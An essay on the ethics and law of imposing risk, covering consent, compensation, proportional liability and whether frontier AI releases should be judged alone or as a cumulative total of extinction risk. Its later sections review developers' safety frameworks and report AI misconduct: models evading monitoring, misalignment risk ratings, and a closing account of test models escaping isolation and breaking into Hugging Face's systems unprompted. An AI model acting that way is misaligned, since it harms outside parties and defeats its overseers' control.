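Consent works well between people who can talk to each other. A passenger who accepts a lift on an icy night, knowing the roads are bad, has no grounds to complain about the danger. The pedestrians along the route have not agreed to the risk, and requiring their permission would give each of them a veto. Hansson points out that people would hold such vetoes over each other. Local residents could stop the driver from using the car, and the driver could stop them from burning coal because the smoke is bad for the driver's health.

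A veto would also let people hold out for more money than they would need to accept the risk. Suppose a factory would bring its owners $10 million and impose a small risk on each of a million people, each of whom would accept the risk for $1. The owners could pay everyone and keep $9 million. But if ten people hold out for $1 million each, the factory will not open.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, cites Samuel Scheffler's 1985 essay on consent and risky activity as one of several works that raise the problem of paralysis. If every risk required the consent of the people exposed to it, almost no action would be permissible. So consent can make some risks legitimate, but it cannot be required for all of them. Steigleder thinks that people have a right to impose certain risks without asking, because a general ban on them would restrict freedom too much. For other risks they need a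 sufficient reason, because a general permission would damage other people's well-being too much. This seems right but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which risks belong in which group, and the people at risk may disagree.

Imposing a risk on people might be justified if they would consent to it when reasonable and well informed, but Hansson doubts that we can work out what they would agree to. If people chose rules for their society without knowing their own position in it, someone who always guards against the worst outcome would reject a world with cars, because they could be killed by one, while someone who maximises expected well-being would probably accept it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which way of choosing is right. Hansson observes that if everyone did choose in the same way, the risk would be justified by their shared way of choosing rather than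 by their agreement.

Hypothetical consent also lacks the force of actual consent. If you agreed to pick someone up at the airport, you have an obligation to do it. But as Fischer and Ennis point out in *Causation and Liability*, you have no such obligation merely because you would have agreed if asked. Similarly, if a pedestrian would have accepted a risk, that may be good evidence that the risk is reasonable, but it doesn't release anyone from a duty to the pedestrian.

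A community can actually give collective consent to a risk. A town can vote on whether to allow a chemical plant, and a fair vote gives residents some control over the danger. But the residents who voted against the plant have not consented to it, and a majority can easily vote to put it in the minority's part of town. The vote also leaves out children and people downwind in the next town, and a vote on an AI release would have to include nearly everyone. A good procedure may make it reasonable for the losers to accept the result, but only if the result treats them fairly, and judging that requires a standard other than the procedure itself.

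### Hansson's exchange of risks

Hansson bases his standard on a right not to be exposed to risks of harm by others, and asks what can override that right. Total benefits greater than the total risks are not enough to override it, because comparing totals leaves out who bears the danger.

Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's drive across the city, but she may gain from a rule that lets everyone drive, including her. Hansson therefore allows people to impose the same risk on each other.

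He then allows them to exchange different risks. One factory endangers its neighbours to make a product they don't use, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something that the first factory's neighbours do use. If the people near the distant factory use the first factory's product, both groups may be better off overall. With enough such exchanges, a whole society can be a system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage.

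Hansson argues that a system of risk-taking can benefit the people it exposes to risk and still be unfair. He imagines a society in which the upper class lives in safety and the lower class does all the dangerous work. The workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society, but hardly anyone would call the arrangement fair. His final proposal is that a risk is acceptable only as part of an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it.

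Jeb, an Amish farmer in Richard Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), is a hard case for this proposal. He lives under a busy flight path and never flies. Over a lifetime he has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane, as do ten million other people who get nothing from air travel. On Hansson's view, the flights are acceptable even though aviation is useless to Jeb, as long as the system as a whole gives him a fair share of its benefits. He may gain a good deal from ambulances and vaccines, for example. But if he has little use for those either, the flights are unacceptable unless the people who benefit find some way to give him more.

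That verdict seems sensible, but judging the whole system can hide bad parts. An airline that skipped its safety inspections could say that Jeb still benefited from modern society overall. Endörfer quotes a principle from Yunmeng Cai that would rule out this defence: people can reasonably reject a risk if others could get a similar benefit with less danger. Hansson's proposal needs a similar principle, so that each risk has to be necessary as well as part of a fair exchange.

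Hansson's rule also needs an account of a fair share. Suppose a thousand people live beside a plant that serves a million customers elsewhere. If everyone gets the same benefit, the neighbours get no more than customers who run no risk. The neighbours' fair share presumably has to be larger, at least by enough to make up for the danger. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't say how to calculate this. The simplest way to increase the neighbours' share is to pay them.

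### Nozick on compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered permitting risky acts if the agent compensates the victims. He defined full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. The agent could pay only the people who are actually harmed, or everyone at risk. Nozick noted that these policies can have much the same result, because people paid for bearing a risk can pool the money and use it to compensate whichever of them gets hurt.

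He did not think compensation could justify everything. If strangers were free to break people's arms as long as they paid in full, people would still be afraid of them. Full compensation also lets the person or company that caused the harm keep all the remaining profit. If a company makes $1,000 by crossing someone's land and does $100 worth of damage, it can pay the owner $100 and keep $900. If it had needed permission, the owner could have bargained for a good part of that $900, so even a fully compensated owner loses something valuable.

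Many agents could not pay for the harm they might cause. Nozick thought that others could forbid them to take the risk, but that a ban on an ordinary and important activity might require compensation. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. He thought the people protected by the ban should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with the cost of taxis.

### Endörfer's farmer

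Endörfer asks what we owe Jeb if debris from a plane tears off his left arm. He stipulates that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Suppose ten million people are at risk and we expect ten of them to be injured. We could pay each victim $500,000, or we could pay each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Either policy costs $5 million on average.

An ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer paying the victims afterward to paying everyone at risk in advance. Each person at risk expects 50 cents under either policy, and would expect more from the advance payment if we raised it to $1. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has just lost his arm that the 50 cents we gave him earlier settled the matter.

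He considers several replies. One is that we would still have a general duty to help Jeb because he is badly hurt. But if this duty covers only a tourniquet and a lift to the hospital, leaving him without a prosthesis or an income still seems callous. If it is generous enough to make up for the whole injury, then ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

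Another reply is that sensible people are averse to risk and would rather have $500,000 if they lose an arm than 50 cents for certain. Endörfer answers that there must be some larger sum, perhaps $10,000, that they would rather have in advance. Paying it to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. Contractualists cannot appeal to that total, however strong a reason against paying it seems, because they cannot add up small burdens on different people. If a billion travellers shared the cost, each would pay only $100.

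It also seems wrong to make Jeb responsible for spending his 50 cents on insurance against a danger that other people created for their own benefit. Fifty cents is the fair premium for $500,000 of cover against a one-in-a-million risk, but real insurers charge more. The callousness objection therefore looks sound, and giving people what they are owed for running a risk does not cancel what they are owed if the harm occurs.

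Endörfer prefers the ex post view, and argues that compensation makes it much less strict than its critics suppose. If the airlines fully compensate Jeb for the injury, nobody on the ground has a stronger complaint than the travellers would have if flying were illegal, so flying is permissible. This argument depends heavily on the stipulation that $500,000 fully makes up for the injury. Many people would refuse to sell an arm at any price, and if no sum fully makes up for the injury, Jeb's complaint against the flights remains.

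### Which risks to permit

Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, objects that philosophers and lawyers often confuse the question of which risks we should permit with the question of who should bear the cost when someone gets hurt. She argues that theories of compensation answer only the second. Before we can say that a careless driver must pay, we need to know how careful drivers have to be, and she thinks critics of cost-benefit analysis have offered no clear alternative way to decide that.

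Whether it is permissible to impose a risk is a different question from whether the people harmed are owed compensation. Endörfer gives the example of people who aim six-chambered guns loaded with five bullets at other people's legs, fire once, and pay for the injuries. This would be wrong even if the payments fully made up for the injuries. Conversely, it may be permissible for an ambulance to speed through traffic even if the people it injures get nothing.

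But the answer to one question can affect the answer to the other. Fried treats driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts because the precautions are different. Similarly, we can treat flying with compensation and flying without it as different policies. Jeb could reasonably reject flying without compensation while having no good objection to flying with it.

A duty to pay in full also separates, to some extent, the risks worth taking from those that aren't. Suppose a factory makes $3 million a year and does $2 million worth of damage to its neighbours' crops. If the owners have to pay for the damage, they will stay in business and nobody will be worse off. If the factory makes only $1 million, they will close it. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same results, which supports Fried's suspicion that the alternatives to it are cost-benefit analysis in disguise. The important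 difference is that cost-benefit analysis would justify running the $3 million factory even if the neighbours received nothing, whereas a duty to pay requires the owners to compensate them.

This method works only when money can repair the damage and the victims can prove who caused it. We cannot use it to decide how much risk of death a factory may impose. So Fried's objection is correct about the most serious risks, for which we need an independent standard, such as a limit on each person's total risk or Hansson's fair exchange.

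### Victims nobody can identify

Suppose a town would normally have 100 cases of a certain cancer over some period, and a factory's pollution adds another ten. Nothing distinguishes the ten from the rest, so each of the 110 patients has a 9.1 per cent chance of being one of the factory's victims.

In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. None of the 110 patients can show this, so the factory pays nothing, although it has given ten of them cancer. Under proportional liability, it would pay each patient 9.1 per cent of the full loss. If the loss is $1 million, each patient gets about $91,000, and the factory pays $10 million in total, which is the cost of ten cancers.

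The usual rule has another odd result, which appears if we vary the number of extra cases.

| Cancers the factory adds to the usual 100 | Chance that a given patient is a victim | Cancers it pays for under the usual rule | Cancers it pays for under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 10 |
| 99 | 49.7% | 0 | 99 |
| 101 | 50.2% | 201 | 101 |

Suppose 100 people would get cancer even without a factory. If the factory is liable only for cases it more likely than not caused, it pays for none when it causes 99 more cancers, but for all 201 when it causes 101 more. Some American courts have openly adopted this kind of threshold. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (Sridharan 2025) quotes an example from the Texas Supreme Court in which a disease affects six in 1,000 people who do not take a drug. The court reasoned that if the disease affects nine in 1,000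 people who take the drug, the drug probably did not cause any particular case. If it affects more than twelve in 1,000, it may be more likely than not that the drug caused a given case.

Patients can improve their chances of winning in court by ruling out other causes. If doctors found that an inherited mutation accounted for 95 of the town's 110 cases, ten of the remaining fifteen patients would be victims of the factory. Each of the fifteen would then have a 67 per cent chance of being a victim, and could win. But for many cancers, no test can rule out other causes.

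Some people will object to making the factory pay anyone on the basis of a percentage. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a Mrs Smith who breaks both legs after swerving to avoid a taxi whose colour she could not see. Six of the ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the others to Green Cab, so it is 60 per cent likely that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident. That seems to meet the civil standard of proof, yet most people are uncomfortable making Red Cab pay.

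Thomson's explanation is that the number of taxis has no suitable causal connection with the accident. If a witness had seen a red taxi, its being red would help explain what the witness saw. Without such evidence, a jury that correctly blamed Red Cab would be right only by luck, and Thomson is sympathetic to the view that it is unjust to hold someone liable on that basis. Sridharan argues that the evidence courts accept in pollution and drug cases also fails Thomson's test, because a doctor who has ruled out the other likely causes would reach the same conclusion even if an unlikely cause were responsible.

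Thomson's test is less of a threat to proportional liability than it seems. She allows that statistics can have the right causal connection. If a company's workforce is far whiter than the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and its refusal to hire a particular black applicant. Similarly, the pollution explains why the town's cancer rate went up. By Thomson's standard, the higher rate is therefore good evidence that the factory caused some of the cancers, but not that it caused any particular one. Under proportional liability, a court has to find only that the factory caused about ten cancers, not which ten.

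However, the court must know that the number is about ten, and it cannot establish that from the town's records alone. Where 100 cases are normal, chance alone will produce 110 or more about one time in six. Hansson gives the example of a substance that raises the incidence of lung cancer among a thousand people from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The substance makes five more people ill, too few to distinguish from random variation. The evidence then has to come from larger studies or from knowledge of how the substance works.

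Proportional liability is also much fairer to the factory than to the victims. Of the $10 million the factory pays, about $9.1 million goes to the hundred patients whose cancers it did not cause. The ten victims share the remaining $0.9 million, a small part of their losses. If the victims can't be identified, the only way to do better for them is to pay all 110 patients in full, and someone other than the factory would have to provide the additional $100 million. A public health system could pay all the patients and recover $10 million from the factory.

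### Sindell and the makers of DES

The best-known legal precedent, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California Supreme Court, 1980), concerns a different kind of ignorance. The plaintiff alleged that DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken, had injured her, but, as *Beyond Enterprise Liability in DES Cases* explains, she could not identify the company that made it. The court allowed her to sue a group of manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, and each was liable in proportion to its own share.

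In the polluted town we know who the culprit is but not who the victims are. The result in *Sindell* is easier to accept because the victims were known, and the uncertainty was about which company had injured each of them. Suppose three companies made 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the pills that injured a hundred people, each of whom lost $1 million. The second company, whose pills injured about thirty people, pays every victim $300,000, or $30 million in all. Each company pays for roughly the harm it did, every victim recovers in full, and no money goes to anyone who wasn't injured.

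It also matters that all the DES companies sold the dangerous drug. Thomson notes that if Red Cab did not cause Mrs Smith's accident, it did nothing wrong. Charging it for 60 per cent of her injuries would therefore risk making an innocent company pay. A DES manufacturer, however, put other people in danger even if, by luck, it did not injure a particular plaintiff.

Thomson thought that people should not have to pay for harm they didn't cause, even if they behaved just as badly as those who did. In *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters carelessly fired towards Summers, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from, so the court held both men liable. According to Fischer and Ennis, Thomson held that if new evidence had shown that the pellet was Tice's, Tice alone should have paid.

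Her argument begins with a person who deliberately injures himself. He can't make a bystander pay for the injury, however badly the bystander was behaving at the time. And whenever a bystander did not cause an injury, the bystander's conduct could have been exactly the same if the victim had injured himself. So nothing about that conduct could make the bystander liable.

Fischer and Ennis reply that the bystander may owe nothing in the first case because the victim deliberately caused the injury, and nobody has to compensate people for injuries they deliberately inflict on themselves. That reason doesn't apply when another hunter shot the victim. This answers the argument convincingly, though it doesn't prove their own view that equally careless people should ideally share the cost. They don't extend that view to a hunter who would have fired just as carelessly but stayed at home with a cold.

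Market-share liability fits Thomson's view over the long run but not in every case, because a company that caused no injuries would pay nothing only on average. New York's highest court went further than California's. In 1989 it refused to excuse a DES manufacturer that could prove it had not made the pills a plaintiff's mother took, because excusing it would upset the match between what companies pay and their market shares. The manufacturer therefore paid someone it had not harmed, in place of people it had harmed who could not prove it. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks compensation is a debt that one particular person owes another, but the alternative is to let companies keep money they owe because the people they owe it to can't be identified.

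Courts have applied the doctrine to very few products because they insist that the products be interchangeable, according to *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron 2004). When products differ in risk, a company's share of sales may not match its share of the injuries. If the second company's pills had been twice as dangerous as the others, it would have caused about 46 per cent of the injuries with 30 per cent of the sales. Rostron proposes extending proportional liability to products that carry different levels of risk. That would be fairer in principle than refusing to compensate anyone, but courts would need to know how dangerous each product was.

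### Harms too large to repair

No payment can compensate a dead person. Endörfer concludes that if Jeb would be killed rather than injured, and the travellers would lose nothing comparable by staying at home, planes should perhaps not fly over places like his farm. He would make an exception where a practice prevents more deaths than it causes, as when a speeding ambulance is expected to kill one person but save two. He admits that this view is demanding.

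Making a company pay a victim's family can still discourage it from taking risks, as long as it has enough money to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but since the company can lose only what it has, its own expected loss is $1 million. It has almost no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

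Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that has to cover the damage will charge for the risk and may insist on precautions. But insurers can run out of money too. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of nuclear power stations to buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund, but it also limits their total liability. Beyond that limit, victims depend on what Congress decides to give them. Insurance also cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

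Those who impose the risk could instead pay people before anything happens. If we value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10, so a company that wanted to impose this risk on all eight billion people would owe them $80 billion. People could spend the money before any disaster, and Hansson might count it towards their fair share of the benefits. But a person who receives $10 has not thereby agreed to the risk, and people who would never have accepted the deal could not refuse it. The payment also does nothing for future generations, who would never exist if the disaster killed everyone.

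In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge AI developers for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He wants courts to act at that point because some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and in the worst cases no courts would be left to order payment. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the harm, plus punitive damages that reflect the disaster it risked. The punitive damages would be highest for accidents of a kind that developers could prevent only by taking precautions that also make a catastrophe less likely. Weil would combine this with strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless, and with compulsory insurance.

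For example, suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, and we again value that risk at $80 billion. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the system will cause a smaller accident of the relevant kind. A court would have to award $800 billion after such an accident for the developer's expected payment to equal $80 billion. A developer that took this seriously would have a very strong reason to make the system safer before releasing it.

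The example also shows problems with the proposal. Hardly any company could pay $800 billion, so part of the threatened award could not be collected unless an insurer covered it, and insurers may not offer that much cover. A jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and if its estimate were ten times too high, the award would be too. Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. A developer that expects to pay billions for a near miss also has a strong incentive to hide it, although everyone else needs to know about near misses.

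The damages also raise a moral problem, because the few people hurt in the smaller accident would receive a fortune for a risk that everyone ran. That might be acceptable if the only aim is to discourage dangerous releases, and the state could take most of the money instead. But the damages would then work like a tax on risk, giving developers a reason to be careful without giving the people they endanger a say in the decision or a share of the money. Damages alone therefore cannot make the risk permissible.

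American law would also have to change, because punitive damages normally require malicious or reckless conduct and Weil wants them to be available without it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the size of the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million worth of harm, that limit would allow about $900 million, roughly a thousandth of what the example requires. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which Weil's supporters could cite. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit.

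Existing laws are much more modest. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, mainly for breaches of its transparency and reporting rules. The European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. But it compensates people only for harm that has already happened, so a developer whose system nearly causes a catastrophe but harms nobody owes nothing under it.

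## Should each frontier AI release be judged alone or as part of a total?

A company that releases a new frontier model every few months is like the Sunday driver, except that it puts everyone in the world at risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks whether a company may take such a risk at all, and warns that limiting the risk of each release separately would not protect us.

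### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back.

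The higher stakes could also favour release, since a very useful AI model may be worth much more to people than five minutes. The uncertainty is a reason for restraint only if the risk might be high, but Häggström thinks it is, and puts the current danger from AI well into double-digit percentages. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on his paper, and no catastrophe followed. That does much to show that the release was permissible on Thomson's objective "ought". But the evidence-relative "ought" depends on what OpenAI could show beforehand, and Häggström puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small.

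He accepts that some risks are too small to matter. A 10⁻³⁰ chance that GPT-5 would end civilisation would be smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He gives that number great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

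He takes a higher limit from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström treats Aaronson's 2 per cent threshold as a rule about AI development in general, under which a risk below 2 per cent is not a good enough reason to stop. Aaronson defines it more narrowly, as the largest risk we would accept, once, in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. A model that is somewhat better at writing code does not provide those answers, so the definition gives no reason to accept a 2 per cent risk for it.

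The parameter is also not a forecast, though some readers took it for one. When pressed, Aaronson gave a probability of about 2 per cent that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would do so in saving humanity. In a later post, *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50 per cent his most worried friends considered sane and the 0.1 per cent his other friends did, which is 2.2 per cent.

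If Altman may impose a 2 per cent risk by releasing GPT-5, Häggström points out, the same limit would presumably apply to GPT-6, to GPT-7 and to every new version of other companies' models. Suppose the risks are independent. The total is 49.7 per cent after 34 releases and 50.7 per cent after 35, so extinction is then more likely than not. After a hundred releases it is 86.7 per cent. To keep the total for 35 releases down to 2 per cent, the risk of each would have to be at most

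1 − 0.98^(1/35) = 0.0577 per cent,

or about one in 1,700. For a hundred releases, it would have to be about one in 5,000. Nobody can set a sensible limit for one release without some idea of how many there will be.

Even people who refuse to add up risks to different people should care about this total, because every release that might kill everyone endangers the same people. Each of us bears the whole total, as Jones does with the driver, whereas arguably nobody bears the combined risk in the case of the two skiers. Tarsney's Minimalism would still judge each release alone, as it does the driver's trips.

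### When releases are not independent

The figure of 35 assumes that the risks are independent, which is unrealistic. Developers train and test their models in similar ways, so a mistake in one safety argument may well recur in others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that current methods have a hidden flaw that gives every release a 20 per cent risk of causing extinction, and that otherwise there is no risk. The first release again carries a 2 per cent risk, but the total for 35 releases is only about 10 per cent, because it cannot exceed the probability that the flaw exists. After ten safe releases, the flaw is much less likely to exist, so the risk from the eleventh is only 0.24 per cent.

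This seems to favour judging each release alone, based on experience so far. But a safe release is evidence about the next one only if the two are similar in the ways that matter, and new models are usually more capable than old ones. Häggström argues that testing has seemed to work mostly because models have not yet been capable enough to seriously challenge it.

Suppose instead that AI becomes fatal at some unknown level of capability, and that each of the next fifty releases is equally likely to be the first to reach it. The first release again carries a 2 per cent risk. If the first ten releases are safe, the fatal one must be among the remaining forty, so the eleventh carries a 2.5 per cent risk.

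| How the risks are related | First release | Eleventh, after ten safe ones | Total for 35 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% | 50.7% |
| Possible flaw shared by all releases | 2% | 0.24% | 10.0% |
| Fatal level of capability somewhere in the next fifty | 2% | 2.5% | 70% |

The last row is a deliberately pessimistic case in which disaster is certain by the fiftieth release. But a regulator who knew only that the next release carried a 2 per cent risk could not tell which row applied. To estimate the total, they would need to know *why* the release might be dangerous. A good safety record is reassuring if the danger comes from a flaw the releases share, but not if it comes from rising capability.

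### Could a successful release end the series?

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, draws a stronger conclusion from the way risks accumulate. It argues that if it is reasonable to risk extinction once, it will be reasonable again later, and eventually the human race will almost certainly die out, so we must refuse to take the risk now.

This doesn't follow if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first risk is 1 per cent and each later one is half the one before, the total stays below 2 per cent however many follow. A commenter on the essay makes the related objection that a sufficiently capable and safe AI system could end later draws from the urn, so an AI company's success might not be one more draw.

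The essay allows an exception if AI would lower other extinction risks by enough, and another if the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. To illustrate the first exception, suppose that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year without AI, or 9.5 per cent over a century, and that a successful AI system would halve the yearly risk. If developers could build that system with one release carrying a 2 per cent risk of extinction, the total risk for the century would fall to 6.8 per cent. With two such releases it would be 8.6 per cent, still lower than without AI, but with three it would be 10.5 per cent, which is higher.

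This is a better argument than the asteroid test for particle colliders, which excused an artificial risk merely because a natural one was larger. Here the new risk would reduce the old one. But the result is very sensitive to the size of the old one. Aaronson puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century from causes such as nuclear war and climate change much higher than 2 per cent. The commenter thinks that literal extinction from anything except AI is vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the yearly risk without AI is 0.01 per cent, the century's total is 1 per cent, and a 2 per cent gamble to halve it would raise the total to 2.5 per cent. (The two may be partly talking past each other, since civilisation could collapse for good without everyone dying.)

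A release earns this kind of credit only to the extent that it helps bring about the safer world. The developer would have to explain how the model lowers other risks, or why fewer dangerous releases will follow it. Rival companies may keep releasing models anyway.

### What developers limit

To keep a running total, developers would need a probability of catastrophe for each release, which the law does not require them to estimate. Levy and Perl (2026) find in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms. In aviation, by contrast, the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour.

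Even that standard limits only the rate of failure, so the expected number of failures grows with hours flown. If 10,000 aircraft each fly for 100,000 hours, a function that just meets the standard will fail once on average. We can accept this because the rest of the world survives a crash and engineers can learn from it. A rate that led to one extinction on average would be unacceptable, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

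Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system, and that statistical tests then establish an upper bound on the actual rate. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, which engineers can test repeatedly. The method would be much harder to apply to the risk of extinction. Showing by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a risk is below 0.0577 per cent would take about 5,200 independent trials without a failure. Developers can't release a model to the world 5,200 times, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

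Frontier AI companies' own rules mostly set limits on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such rules since a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

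OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, sorts capabilities into three tiers. In the top tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can act so stealthily that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some of the harms that could result, but it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It deploys the model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it doesn't express as a number. As a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

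According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether all the protections together are sufficient for that model's capabilities and the access it will have. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

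Safety cases could help in assessing the total risk from frontier AI releases if each one listed the assumptions it shared with earlier cases. Otherwise, thirty-five separately convincing cases might all depend on the same mistaken premise without anyone noticing.

Anthropic uses both capability thresholds and verbal risk ratings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still released the model. In November it again rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.2, which the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested before release, according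 to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to considering a total, because it covers several models together, including unreleased ones. But its conclusions are hard to add up. It finds it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, and that a catastrophe follows whenever the safeguards fail. The risk is then 0.4 per cent if "very unlikely" means 1 per cent, and 2 per cent if it means 5 per cent. Over 35 independent assessments with the same wording, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 13 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second.

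Comparing each model with the one before can also hide a rising total. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the biological risk from its latest model does not cross the next threshold, and he thinks the company's judgments are usually good. But he complains that "the frog continues to boil": each model is a modest improvement on the last, and it is unclear how high a test result would count as crossing the threshold.

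The arithmetic supports him. If the first release carries a 0.1 per cent risk and each later one is a tenth riskier than the last, the 35th carries a 2.6 per cent risk, and the total risk across all 35 is about 24 per cent. A threshold would catch this if it stayed fixed. Anthropic's August report changed two of its thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, but they make it harder to compare one year's releases with the next year's.

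Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, likewise sets "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger, and Häggström groups it with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to define tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by standards they set themselves.

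| Rules | Form of the limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds, then a judgment about the remaining risk | One model at each stage |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and verbal grades of risk | One model in a system card, several in a risk report |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels | One model |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers defined by the developer, mainly by capability | One model |
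| Aviation | Probability of failure | One function, per hour |

None of the AI rules in the table sets a maximum probability of catastrophe for a whole series of releases. A capability limit can still restrict the total risk. If the main danger is that some future model will be the first to reach a fatal level of capability, stopping below that level removes the danger, however many models developers release. But nobody knows where that level is. And if every model at a given level carries a separate risk, because any of them might be misaligned or misused, the total risk still grows with the number of models.

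OpenAI's leaders now favour limits that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek press, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

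Enforcement matters because a company can abandon its own limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a critic's objection that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the critic by listing costly precautions the company had taken, including delaying a Mythos model.

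### Harm before release

A model can endanger outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic has disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests and gave them as the reason for raising its estimate of catastrophic risk to "low".

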